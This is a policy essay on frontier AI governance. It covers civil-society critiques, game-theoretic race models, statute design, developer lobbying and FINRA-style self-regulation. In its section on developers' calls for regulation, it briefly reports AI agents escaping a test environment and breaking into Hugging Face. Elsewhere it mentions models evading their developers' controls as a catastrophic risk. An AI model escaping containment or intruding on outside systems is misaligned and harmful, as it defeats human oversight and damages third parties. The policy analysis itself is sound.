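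The 2024 shadow report makes this complaint in the most detail. Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, and three other senators held nine closed forums on AI between September and December 2023. Their roadmap, published in May 2024, proposed $32 billion for research and development but did not commit the Senate to any particular regulation. The shadow report gathered 206 sources on the harms of AI under eleven headings, including racial justice, immigration, labour, competition and climate. Its contributors say the roadmap covered only a handful of these issues, which it left for committees to "consider", and ignored several others, including the concentration of power in large technology companies and harms to poor, disabled and immigrant people.

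Access Now's *U.S. lawmakers should govern AI to help people* notes that the 30-page roadmap referred to "bias" only three times, twice in the appendix. Spencer Overton, a law professor, counted 28 uses of "innovation". Word counts are crude evidence, since a short passage can create a strong duty. The missing subjects are better evidence, but they don't show that companies caused the omissions, because senators who wanted to promote an American industry might have written much the same document without them.

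Critics have often accused developers of talking about distant catastrophe to avoid dealing with present harm. In 2023 Accountable Tech and its partners listed warnings of human extinction among the tactics that let industry leaders look thoughtful while delaying accountability. An open letter that spring asked companies to pause work on more powerful systems, and Data & Society called it "a clever bit of rhetoric". Data & Society accepted that some signatories were sincere, but thought they had wrongly assumed that the industry should decide what was safe enough for society.

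Twelve civil-society participants at the Bletchley summit made a more careful argument in the *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), published through the Center for Democracy & Technology. They asked governments to regulate the full range of risks, starting with the harms that a decade of research had documented. They wrote that society will be unprepared for tomorrow's problems if it lacks the institutions, laws and powers to deal with today's.

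That argument is persuasive about general powers, because a regulator that has learned to demand documents, inspect a system and fine its owner can use those skills against any danger. It is less persuasive about specialised knowledge, since an agency learns very little from enforcing housing law about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Anyone who expects a catastrophe within a few years will also not want to wait for the groundwork.

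Much of the evidence of present harm concerns systems simpler than frontier models, such as facial recognition and software that screens job applicants. A developer could fairly reply that those belong in laws on policing and employment. Critics answer that holding a separate conversation about frontier AI is also a choice of agenda, because it uses up Congress's limited time. Congress has not acted on either kind of system. The Economic Policy Institute, a labour-oriented think tank, complained in 2026 that nearly two years after the roadmap the Senate had yet to consider comprehensive legislation.

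The accusation also fits some years better than others. By July 2025, the People's AI Action Plan was attacking an industry agenda of American "AI dominance" that had little to do with extinction. That agenda included a failed attempt to win ten years' immunity from state AI laws. The critics' lasting complaint is that companies choose the subject of the debate, whatever that subject is.

Since then many of the critics have started taking catastrophe seriously. The call for a moratorium lists the possible threat to humanity's existence alongside fraud, surveillance, lost entry-level jobs and concentrated wealth. Fight for the Future, which endorsed the shadow report in 2024, now calls unregulated AI an existential threat to human rights, "if not humanity itself". Supporters of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and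 the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. Pause AI and the Future of Life Institute, which campaign about extinction, also support it.

Some disagreement about priorities remains. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) asks governments above all to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and mentions human-rights violations among several other risks. Many labour and civil-rights groups would put human-rights violations first. But these groups can now object to developers defining the distant danger without believing that it is invented.

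### Costs without a say

Data & Society argues that AI companies push risk onto people who neither buy nor sell their products. Police use of AI is one example. A letter in Issues in Science and Technology's *Inviting Civil Society Into the AI Conversation* cites reporting by WIRED that nearly 12 million Americans, an estimated 70% of them Black or Hispanic, live in neighbourhoods where police have installed AI sensors to detect gunshots. Police departments buy the sensors from the manufacturer, but residents live with any false alarms.

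People harmed in ways the market doesn't account for would ordinarily complain to their representatives. The shadow report argues that the heaviest harms fall on groups with less political power to demand attention, so politics does not fully make up for the market's failure. A catastrophe from frontier AI would spread the harm much more widely, and most of the people at risk would have no vote in the country where the developers are based.

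These are reasons to expect bad rules, but the argument from democratic legitimacy applies even if the rules are good. Erman and Furendal use an account on which a decision is democratic to the extent that the people it affects have an equal say in it, directly or through representatives. Someone may decide on other people's behalf only if authorised by voters or by a body that voters chose. Nobody has authorised a technology company to do so. Even a company that faithfully passed on the public's concerns would lack the authority, because it would have appointed itself.

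Erman and Furendal allow companies a smaller role. A company can strengthen democratic values by being open about its work and accountable for it. They call such a company an "agent of democracy", but not a "democratic agent", which would have the authority to decide for others.

This argument is strong against arrangements in which companies make the final decision, like the White House accord. It is weaker against a developer that drafts a bill, because elected legislators still have to vote for it. A critic of such drafting has to rely on the part of the argument about equal terms, and show that the draft gave the developer far more influence than the people affected. This can happen when a promise becomes a statute, because most of the choices are made before legislators vote. The Schwartz Reisman Institute warns that the industry may have drawn up its principles without democratic considerations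 in mind.

In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler (2026) is concerned with making AI labs' decisions serve the public interest. That concern would remain under almost any law, because developers would still decide what to build.

### What unions and rights groups would bring

Even if developers should not lead, supporters of civil society still have to show what its organisations would add. Their best argument is that these organisations would bring knowledge that developers find hard to get. Before release, a developer can measure how often a model gives a wrong answer, but it has a harder time finding out what happens when a hospital buys the model, cuts staff and expects the remaining nurses to act on the model's advice. The Bletchley communiqué asks researchers to study AI systems where people use them, and to consider whether a task needs AI at all.

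In the other letter to *Issues in Science and Technology*, the director of a Quebec research centre on inequality says community groups could question what a system is for, look for bias in its training data, and test it against the circumstances of the people they work with. These groups might raise problems that developers miss because developers live so far from those circumstances. The Economic Policy Institute makes a similar point about work. Employers have used automated systems in ways that harm workers for years, so unions have seen some of the problems before.

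Unions also have standing in this debate because their members elect their leaders and will have to work with whatever AI an employer installs. When the People's AI Action Plan was launched, Cathy Kennedy, the president of National Nurses United, objected to trying out untested AI on patients and to using it to cut labour costs. The coalition behind the plan wants teachers, workers, healthcare providers and parents to "drive" decisions about where institutions use AI, not just comment on them. Those decisions could include never using some kinds of AI.

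Finally, these groups often keep watching after legislators have moved on. Community leaders in Baltimore successfully sued to end a police aerial surveillance programme that had recorded the movements of nearly 90% of the city's 585,000 residents. In Pasco County, Florida, a coalition persuaded the Justice Department to stop funding a programme that used software to predict crime. Neither case involved a frontier model or brought the compensation that campaigners thought people deserved. In both cases, though, outsiders found and stopped a harmful use of technology after officials had approved it.

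Many charities and community groups are not equipped to take part in the policy debate on frontier AI. In a survey by Imagine Canada, 61% of the charities that responded didn't understand how AI might apply to their own sector. Researchers often expect community groups to contribute staff time before they can join a project. Such groups would have little influence at a hearing without funding for training and preparation.

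### The expertise objection

The most serious objection to this case is that the relevant expertise is inside the companies. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* describes how research, datasets and products have moved from public to private hands. Erman and Furendal accept that legislators may need to listen to technical experts when a field moves this fast, and that doing so may improve the rules, though it does not make them more democratic.

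One reply is that engineers have expertise on the technical question of how likely a model is to help an amateur make a weapon, but no special authority on how much of that risk the public should accept, or in return for what. The signatories of the moratorium call are addressing the second question when they object to "a handful of private companies" deciding how much danger is acceptable.

The division is clean enough to work with, although somebody has to choose what to measure, and that choice depends on what people care about. Even the Cato Institute, which wants little regulation, has described a scheme in which technical experts test models and a federal agency makes the final decision on whether to keep one off the market.

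Accountable Tech and its partners cite drug regulation, which is a counterexample to the claim that whoever knows most must lead. A drug company knows more about its drug than the US Food and Drug Administration does, so it runs the trials and hands over the results. But the agency sets the standard and decides whether to approve the drug, and only about one in ten drugs that enter trials wins approval. The groups don't necessarily want the same system for AI, where regulation would have to move faster.

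Some expertise also exists outside the companies. The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of organisations that test AI systems independently, and its September 2026 letter on the conditions for independent testing attracted more than 200 signatures. These evaluators can't examine a model without its developer's permission, so developers keep some control over what outsiders can know until someone else sets the terms of access. This is why the Bletchley signatories wanted regulators and researchers to set those terms.

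The expertise objection does show that developers shouldn't be kept out of drafting entirely. A definition of "frontier model" that no engineer had checked might cover the wrong systems or none. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* adds the political argument that technology companies already have enormous influence through lobbying the public can't see, and that a formal role would bring this influence into a process that also includes government and outsiders. Companies with a formal role could still lobby in private, but so could companies without one, and the public would then see even less of their influence.

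### Whom the advocates represent

Advocacy groups have interests of their own. They need donations and compete for attention, and some share funders. The shadow report contrasts industry representatives, who "will always prioritize their bottom line", with civil-society representatives, who put the public interest first. This is too flattering to civil society. A nurses' union, for example, wants to protect both patients and nurses' jobs, and these aims can conflict if a tool improves care while reducing the need for staff. The union's interest is legitimate, but legislators should still allow for it.

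Critics of developers can make their case without claiming to be disinterested themselves. They can argue that a discussion among groups with different interests is harder for any one group to distort, and that developers have far more money to distort it with. This argument supports including a wide range of participants, but not putting a single coalition in charge in place of the companies.

Nobody elected these groups either. Erman and Furendal apply the same test to them as to companies, and find that most don't yet have the authority to decide for others. States that agreed on laws for AI could give civil society groups that authority by delegating work to them, much as states gave the International Committee of the Red Cross a mandate to monitor humanitarian law under the Geneva Conventions. The Bletchley signatories acknowledged that they were "a limited few" who could not speak for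 all the communities AI affects, particularly outside the Global North.

The number of statements can also make agreement look broader than it is. The AI Now Institute helped to write the 2023 framework and the shadow report, signed the Bletchley communiqué and launched the People's AI Action Plan. According to EPIC (2024), 53 organisations and advocates, including EPIC, released the shadow report. Many of them joined the 2025 coalition. The agreement among those four texts therefore comes partly from a single network.

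Beyond that network, civil society groups disagree about a lot. Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* reports overwhelmingly negative reactions to the Senate roadmap, with the sharpest criticism from civil-rights and economic-justice advocates. But Public Knowledge, a consumer-rights group, called the roadmap "an important step forward" even though it supported many of the shadow report's goals. Accountable Tech and its partners distrust regimes that rely mainly on audits, while the moratorium's supporters would require independent certification before a developer could release a model.

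The differences became clearer in the autumn of 2026. Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* publicised a demand that developers immediately stop building and selling frontier models. Weeks later, *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance* called for cooperation that included those developers. Pielemeier compared that letter with three others published since July, including the employees' and the evaluators', and found that few people had signed more than one. The organisers had worked separately and wanted different things.

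A legislator who wanted to follow civil society that autumn would have had to choose which part of it to follow. Neither the signatories nor the developers could make that choice for everyone else, but legislators at least have a mandate from voters to make it.

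## The case for binding legislation

A legislature, unlike a developer or an advocacy group, can impose rules on a company that never agreed to them. The White House commitments of 2023 had no penalties and no watchdog, so Griffin (2023), who runs public policy at Mozilla, called them "nothing more than a handshake agreement" in *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a related point in November 2026, writing that even if most developers operate safely, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

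A statute can also require companies to give definite answers to questions they would rather leave open, and punish false answers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and that it is unclear who makes the final decision. Several companies measure the danger of their own model relative to competitors' models, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking a promise.

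Only a legislature can repeal a statute, so it is harder to undo than a company policy or a presidential order. A new chief executive can rewrite a safety policy in a week. President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI oversight soon after returning to office, as ABC News notes. A statute can also give injured people a remedy by specifying who may sue, for what, and what they have to prove.

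Binding legislation would matter little if AI companies were going to be careful anyway, and most of the people who run them say they want to be. The usual explanation of why they might not be is a simple model from game theory.

### The race as a two-company game

Suppose companies A and B are each building a stronger model. Each can be careful and finish its safety work before moving on, or it can go fast. The numbers show each company's payoff in whatever it values, mainly profit, with A's payoff first.

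| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A goes fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by going fast. Going fast is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both go fast and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had been careful.

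This is the prisoner's dilemma that Wildeford described, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied it to the summer's debate about slowing down. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) makes the argument without numbers. A company sure of being first would invest in safety to the extent that customers, courts and regulators rewarded it, but competition can cause it to invest less.

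Real companies interact more than once, and that can change the result. Suppose A and B agree to be careful, and each will go fast forever if the other breaks the agreement. Let δ be the weight a company gives the next round relative to the current one, so a payoff of 3 next round is worth 3δ now.

- Staying careful is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which equals 3/(1 − δ).
- Breaking the agreement is worth 4 now and 2 in every later round, or 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ).
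- Staying careful is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4 − 2δ, which means δ ≥ ½.

Two companies that value the next round at least half as much as the current one can keep a voluntary agreement without any law. This is a good argument for industry accords, but frontier AI may not meet its conditions.

One condition is that each company can see what the other is doing. If B notices a breach one round late, A receives the payoff of 4 twice before the punishment starts, and the weight A must place on future payoffs to keep it from breaching rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. Developers can easily hide a breach for a while because they use models internally before releasing them.

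Voluntary restraint also depends on companies caring enough about later rounds to fear punishment for breaking it. A company that expects its next model to automate AI research, and perhaps to put it permanently ahead, has little reason to fear that punishment. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which was signed by company employees, states that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating that research. Voluntary restraint may therefore be weakest when people most want it. The punishment is also a problem for the public, because it consists of both companies going fast.

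Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study a more realistic version in which two firms can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and widening that gap never makes it less likely. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, restraint is an equilibrium but racing is not, because at least one firm would do better by changing course. In between, both are equilibria. Faster safety research favours restraint, while delays in observing a rival's internal progress make restraint harder to sustain.

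In the middle range, legislation might move both firms from racing to restraint and then need little enforcement. But the firms in this model count only their own lost profits, so they may keep racing at a level of risk that the public would not accept.

These games are all highly simplified. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) objects that existing models mostly assume the winner takes everything and leave out the social setting in which companies work. Shared safety benchmarks, joint testing or an agreement to share extraordinary profits could make cooperation easier than the models suggest. The numbers in the table illustrate how a race could defeat good intentions, but they aren't estimates.

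### What a fine has to do

In the table, a company gains 1 by going fast, whatever its rival does. Suppose a legislature sets a fine F for going fast and the regulator catches a breach with probability p. A company that goes fast then expects to pay pF in fines, so being careful is better whenever pF exceeds 1. This holds even if the companies are impatient and don't trust each other.

It does depend on both numbers. If going fast is worth a billion dollars and the regulator catches one breach in ten, the fine has to be more than ten billion. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a similar calculation for data protection, with illustrative figures in Indian rupees:

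- Complying costs a company 100 million a year.
- A company that doesn't comply risks a fine of 2.5 billion and a loss of reputation worth another 1 billion.
- The chance that a breach occurs and the regulator detects and punishes it is 15%.

The expected loss is 525 million, about five times the cost of complying. Complying would still be cheaper if the chance of a fine were only 3%. The fine in that example is already large, so the weak point is the regulator's ability to detect breaches. With frontier AI, detection could be weak and fines could also be too small, because the gain from being first may be far larger than any fine legislators would be willing to set.

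A fine is also imposed only after the harm is done, which is too late if the harm is catastrophic, so several of the proposals before Congress would let the government stop a model as well as punish its developer.

An American fine can't reach a Chinese company either, and Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to competition between the two countries. According to Stanton, Amodei's answer is to combine domestic regulation with controls on selling chips to China, blocks on remote access to data centres and better protection against theft, so that American companies could slow down without losing as much of their lead. This is reasonable if the measures work, but it makes the case for a domestic statute depend partly on them.

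### When both companies gain

Suppose the payoffs change so that two careful companies still get 3 each, but two fast ones get 4 each. If only one goes fast, it gets 5 and the careful one gets 2. The public loses 10 when both go fast and nothing when both are careful.

The companies no longer have a dilemma, because they are better off when both go fast and would have no reason to negotiate anything else. More patience or better monitoring of each other would not help. When both go fast, the companies gain 2 between them and everyone else loses 10, so the harm continues until someone with authority over both companies acts on behalf of those harmed. A fine still works, although pF must now exceed 2.

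In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players get 2 each per round and two safe players get 1 each, but an unsafe player risks losing everything. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. They would therefore prefer mutual safety only if the chance of disaster were above about 13%. Two companies with these payoffs would prefer a one-in-ten risk of disaster to mutual safety, and the calculation leaves out any harm to other people.

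Developers' incentive to agree on limits probably depends on the harm. A model that escaped human control could ruin its developer along with everyone else, so developers have a selfish reason to want a joint slowdown. Fraud, unfair hiring software and lost jobs fall mostly on other people, and developers as a group may profit from the products that cause them. Industry agreements can help with harms that also threaten developers, but they offer little protection against the harms that unions and civil-rights groups stress, even if every company keeps its word.

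### Kinds of statute

The lightest proposals require transparency. A developer must publish its safety framework and report serious incidents, as the California, New York and Illinois laws require. These duties don't forbid anything, but they make breaches easier to detect, which raises p in the game. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that Anthropic wanted no more than this at first because the form of the danger was unclear in 2023 and 2024, and a detailed law could have demanded useless paperwork while missing the real risks. Transparency would produce evidence that legislators could use to write narrower and stronger rules. By June 2026, he thought that evidence was available.

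A stricter option is to review models before release. Amodei modelled his proposal for compulsory outside testing on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. A government agency or an authorised private body would run the tests, which would also cover automated AI research. The government could block a model that failed, but only for a danger the tests covered, and with protections against political favouritism.

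A review at release does not cover what the company does with the model beforehand. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) therefore expanded the proposal to include risk assessments when training or internal use begins, and evaluators who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Amodei also wanted a waiting period before a much more capable model could help build its successor. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei suggested the law require 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic voluntarily waits 14.

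Licensing requires a company to get permission before it builds frontier models, whereas pre-release review lets it build what it likes until somebody objects to a particular model. A company that behaves badly can lose its license, and this threat is powerful because it puts the whole business at stake. However, licensing may also keep new competitors out.

Under a duty of care, the law sets a goal and companies choose how to meet it. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill of this kind in September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block certain unsafe models, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court. A broad duty doesn't go out of date when testing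 methods change, but a company may not know whether it has done enough until a regulator or judge decides.

Liability lets a company choose how to act and makes it pay afterwards for any harm. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, plans a bill to clarify that companies can be responsible when their AI systems act in harmful ways, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Liability suits the second game well because it shifts the public's loss to the company and compensates the people harmed. It works badly when victims can't trace the harm to a model, or when the damage exceeds what the company could pay.

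Most serious bills combine several of these. Under the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan introduced with the Republican Jay Obernolte in July 2026, licensed outside evaluators would assess developers for catastrophic risk. Developers themselves would not need a licence, so this is a form of review rather than licensing.

### Developers' calls for regulation

Sam Altman of OpenAI made the best-known early appeal in May 2023, when he asked a Senate committee to regulate increasingly powerful AI (O'Brien, 2023, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*). He proposed a new federal agency to license and audit the most capable models. He later told Axios that he had expected Congress to establish a basic framework after that hearing, which it did not do (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026).

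Two years later Altman was back in the Senate with a different message. He wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", according to Fortune (2025). According to a summary quoted in thezvi's blog post *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, he said it would be "disastrous" to make developers vet their systems before release. In early June 2026 he was still lobbying against compulsory government approval of new models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026).

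OpenAI's own agents then escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. By the end of July, Altman was supporting legislation to slow AI development, according to Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026). On 9 September, his head of global affairs, Lehane, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that AI-accelerated research "demands more than voluntary commitments" and asked Congress to pass compulsory national rules before it adjourned. His list included common tests, independent assessment and incident reporting, but not government approval before release.

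A few days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) offered to admit embedded evaluators at once and asked governments to require the same of other developers. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to jointly limit the rate of progress, and said that some forms of coordination would need government support because they were legally difficult. Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably.

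*Pacing the Frontier*, the July staff letter, calls on the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing the whole frontier. It doesn't propose a statute, though people sometimes cite it as another call for legislation. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

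The letter is also less independent of the companies than the phrase "staff letter" suggests. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The letter is still good evidence that many people close to the technology think no company can safely slow down alone. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that nobody was willing to stop alone, and compared the point at which AI can build ever better AI to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction".

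The first game gives a reason to believe developers who say they want a law. A fine that binds both companies raises each one's payoff from 2 to 3, so a company can sincerely want a law out of self-interest. Some developers have also made sacrifices before any law required them. Anthropic delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Lehane endorsed four California bills and said OpenAI had reconsidered some it had not previously supported.

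By the same reasoning, developers can be expected to welcome laws that solve their shared problem and resist laws against harms they profit from, so their support for one law is little evidence that they would support another. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his appeal. A leading company has less to lose from a slowdown that keeps every company in its current position. Some critics went further and called OpenAI's April 2026 policy ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism", according to the headline of Goldman (2026), *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*.

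Draft legislation is a better test of a developer than an essay, because a bill has to state exactly when the government may act. In October 2026 Politico obtained a bill that Anthropic had quietly been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

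*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the least troublesome audit. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft would not require the judge to consider the harm of allowing it. Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and automated AI research.

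Hashim thinks the company was protecting itself from a capricious administration. That is a fair reason to want a court involved, given ARI's account of officials holding back models on unspecified criteria, but it doesn't explain why the judge should weigh only one side's harms. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after the criticism. Amodei's November principles would let the government use a defined administrative process to block both releases and internal training that posed an unacceptable risk. Readers can judge how serious Anthropic is about that power by whether its next draft includes it.

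### Keeping a statute current

Defenders of self-regulation say that any law on AI will soon be out of date. Lawfare argues more specifically that many bills treat AI as a static technology and define it in terms that may not fit future models.

Legislators can avoid much of this by regulating what a model can do instead of how its developer built it, and by letting an agency update the details. Lehane asks for rules of this kind, which would "evolve as the technology does". By contrast, Anthropic's leaked draft would not have let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so any improvement would have needed a new act of Congress.

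An agency with the flexibility to tighten a rule quickly can also loosen it quickly or use it against a company the president dislikes. Requiring officials to publish their reasons and letting companies appeal would reduce that danger, but would also slow the agency down. Congress has to decide how much speed to give up for these protections, but it faces the same choice in regulating aviation and medicines, and that isn't a reason to have no statute.

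In September 2026, the lawmakers behind the three state laws called on developers to negotiate a joint framework, verifiable by outsiders, for pacing their work (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). They thought AI would probably advance faster than governments could act, but they did not see the framework as a replacement for state, federal or international action. Their position fits the first game well, since a verifiable agreement can hold for a time among companies that expect to keep dealing with each other.

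### Conflicting state laws and preemption

Industry groups and several think tanks object to state laws because developers may face fifty different sets of rules. Strictly speaking, two laws conflict only if obeying one means breaking the other. Publishing a safety framework in California doesn't stop a company from publishing one in New York, and a developer can usually satisfy both states by following the stricter law. Developers would still have to handle different definitions, forms and deadlines, but the cost is small for the few very large companies that these laws cover.

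A better argument for federal law is that state laws can affect people who can't vote for the legislators who pass them. If California halted training at a company based there, its legislators would be deciding for people in Ohio. Anyone who objects to developers making national decisions without a mandate should take this argument seriously. But it supports passing a national statute, not removing state laws before one exists.

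Congress can preempt state law by setting a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not. The Senate negotiators' draft would override state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act would displace state laws on frontier AI but leave others, such as those on child safety, in place. Anthropic's leaked draft was similar, but it would also have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is under existing law.

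That draft is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's published position. In June, the company's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposed preemption unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as the paper's proposed framework, and said preemption should be "surgical". Anthropic's head of federal affairs later conceded that the leaked wording was "not precise enough".

OpenAI has tried another route, which Lehane calls "reverse federalism". States would pass similar laws, creating a national standard in practice that Congress would eventually adopt. Semafor describes the strategy as a way to make up for the lack of federal law. This approach weakens the complaint that state laws conflict, because states that copy one another don't produce fifty different sets of rules.

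OpenAI still wants Congress to override state laws eventually. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's blueprint specifies preemption far more fully than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the bodies that would assess models. Congress can cancel a state law on the day a bill takes effect, but an agency needs time to hire staff, write standards and approve evaluators. Unless the bill keeps state laws in force until the federal tests are running, developers could face weaker rules in the meantime than they do now.

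## The case for supervised self-regulation and outside auditors

A federal agency that needs time to hire staff and write standards could hand much of that work to a private body and keep the final decision. Supporters of this arrangement accept much of the case for legislation, because Congress would have to set up the body and make developers obey it. They also accept one argument for self-regulation, that the people who understand frontier models best work in the industry and government pay and hiring rules make it hard to recruit them.

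The United States already uses supervised self-regulation for stockbrokers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation, writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Industry fees fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's. In April 2026, *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026), by a Harvard law student, proposed a similar body for frontier AI. Google adopted the structure in its June blueprint under the name "FARO". By July, according to Lawfare, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a version for the White House. Claims Journal (2026) reported that this version left open which tests the body would run, who would pay for it and what the SEC would do.

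### How a FINRA for AI would work

Thomas proposes building on the Frontier Model Forum. Congress would create a new agency, which would recognise the Forum as the industry's official rule-writer.

| | Frontier Model Forum today | FINRA | Thomas's AI body |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Membership** | Voluntary | Compulsory for brokerage firms | Compulsory above set levels of computing power, revenue and research spending |
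| **Rules** | Members coordinate on managing risk | FINRA writes them and the SEC approves them | The Forum writes them and the new agency approves them |
| **Discipline** | No legal power to punish | Fines, repayment to customers, suspension, permanent bans | Fines, suspension of a model, a ban in extreme cases |
| **Government override** | None | The SEC can reverse rules and hear appeals | The agency has the final say on rules and penalties |

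A statute would also protect the Forum's members from the antitrust suits that competitors risk when they agree among themselves to delay their products. Rival brokers can follow common standards of conduct without that risk because Congress wrote FINRA's role into law.

Thomas would copy FINRA's two procedures for changing its rules. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it while the public comments. A full rewrite needs public comment and SEC approval first, which often takes a few months. An AI body could therefore replace an outdated test almost immediately, but would need approval to change the test's purpose.

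Thomas gives an example of how discipline would work:

1. A developer's new model scores above a set level on the Forum's test for help with biological weapons.
2. The developer has to run a further set of safety tests and submit the results before release.
3. If the results are poor, it has to add safeguards or hold the model back.
4. If it releases the model anyway, the Forum suspends the model and fines the developer, with the force of federal law.
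5. If the Forum does nothing, the agency can sue to suspend the model, provided Congress has given it the power that the SEC has over brokers.

The agency's power to sue matters because the Forum might have only a dozen members, and companies that deal with each other constantly may hesitate to punish one another. FINRA loses little in fees when it expels one broker out of 3,000, but an AI body that banned OpenAI or Google would lose a large part of its income. Thomas acknowledges that a small membership concentrates power, and asks for strong whistleblower protection and an agency willing to intervene. He also points out that an agency can watch a dozen companies much more closely than the SEC can watch thousands.

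Each member would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors whom the agency approves. The SEC requires most of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry. With twelve developers on the board, the same rule would require at least thirteen independent directors, and it might be hard to find that many people who understand frontier AI and have no ties to a developer.

The US Constitution also limits how much power Congress can give a private body. The Cato Institute (2026) explains that courts allow private organisations to help regulate only if public officials keep ultimate authority. Loose supervision would let a private body use public power without enough accountability, while tight supervision would bring back the delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine Securities before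 the SEC had reviewed the decision. Waiting for a review is tolerable in a dispute over a broker's licence but could be dangerous when a harmful model is already on sale, so Congress would probably need to let the agency itself order an emergency suspension.

That would give the White House a powerful tool. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), the law professor Gadinis prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the president controls. Thomas's design would only partly meet this concern, since an administration that controlled the supervising agency could still use the override against a company it disliked. Some conservatives instead distrust the private half of the arrangement. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) cites an earlier Examiner article that argued for abolishing bodies like FINRA as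 an "administrative state inside the administrative state", but concludes that the form may suit AI because ordinary federal rulemaking is so slow.

### Competing private regulators

Under Thomas's plan, a single body regulates the whole industry. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, instead propose "regulatory markets", in which several such bodies compete. Clark was working at OpenAI when they first published the proposal in 2019, so it too is partly a developer's idea.

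In a regulatory market, the government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that they can achieve it. Every developer must hire a licensed regulator and follow its rules, but may choose which one. The regulators compete to find methods that work better or cost less, and the government checks their results and withdraws the licence of any that fall short. Officials would need to be able to tell whether a regulator had made a model safe, but would not need to know how to do it themselves.

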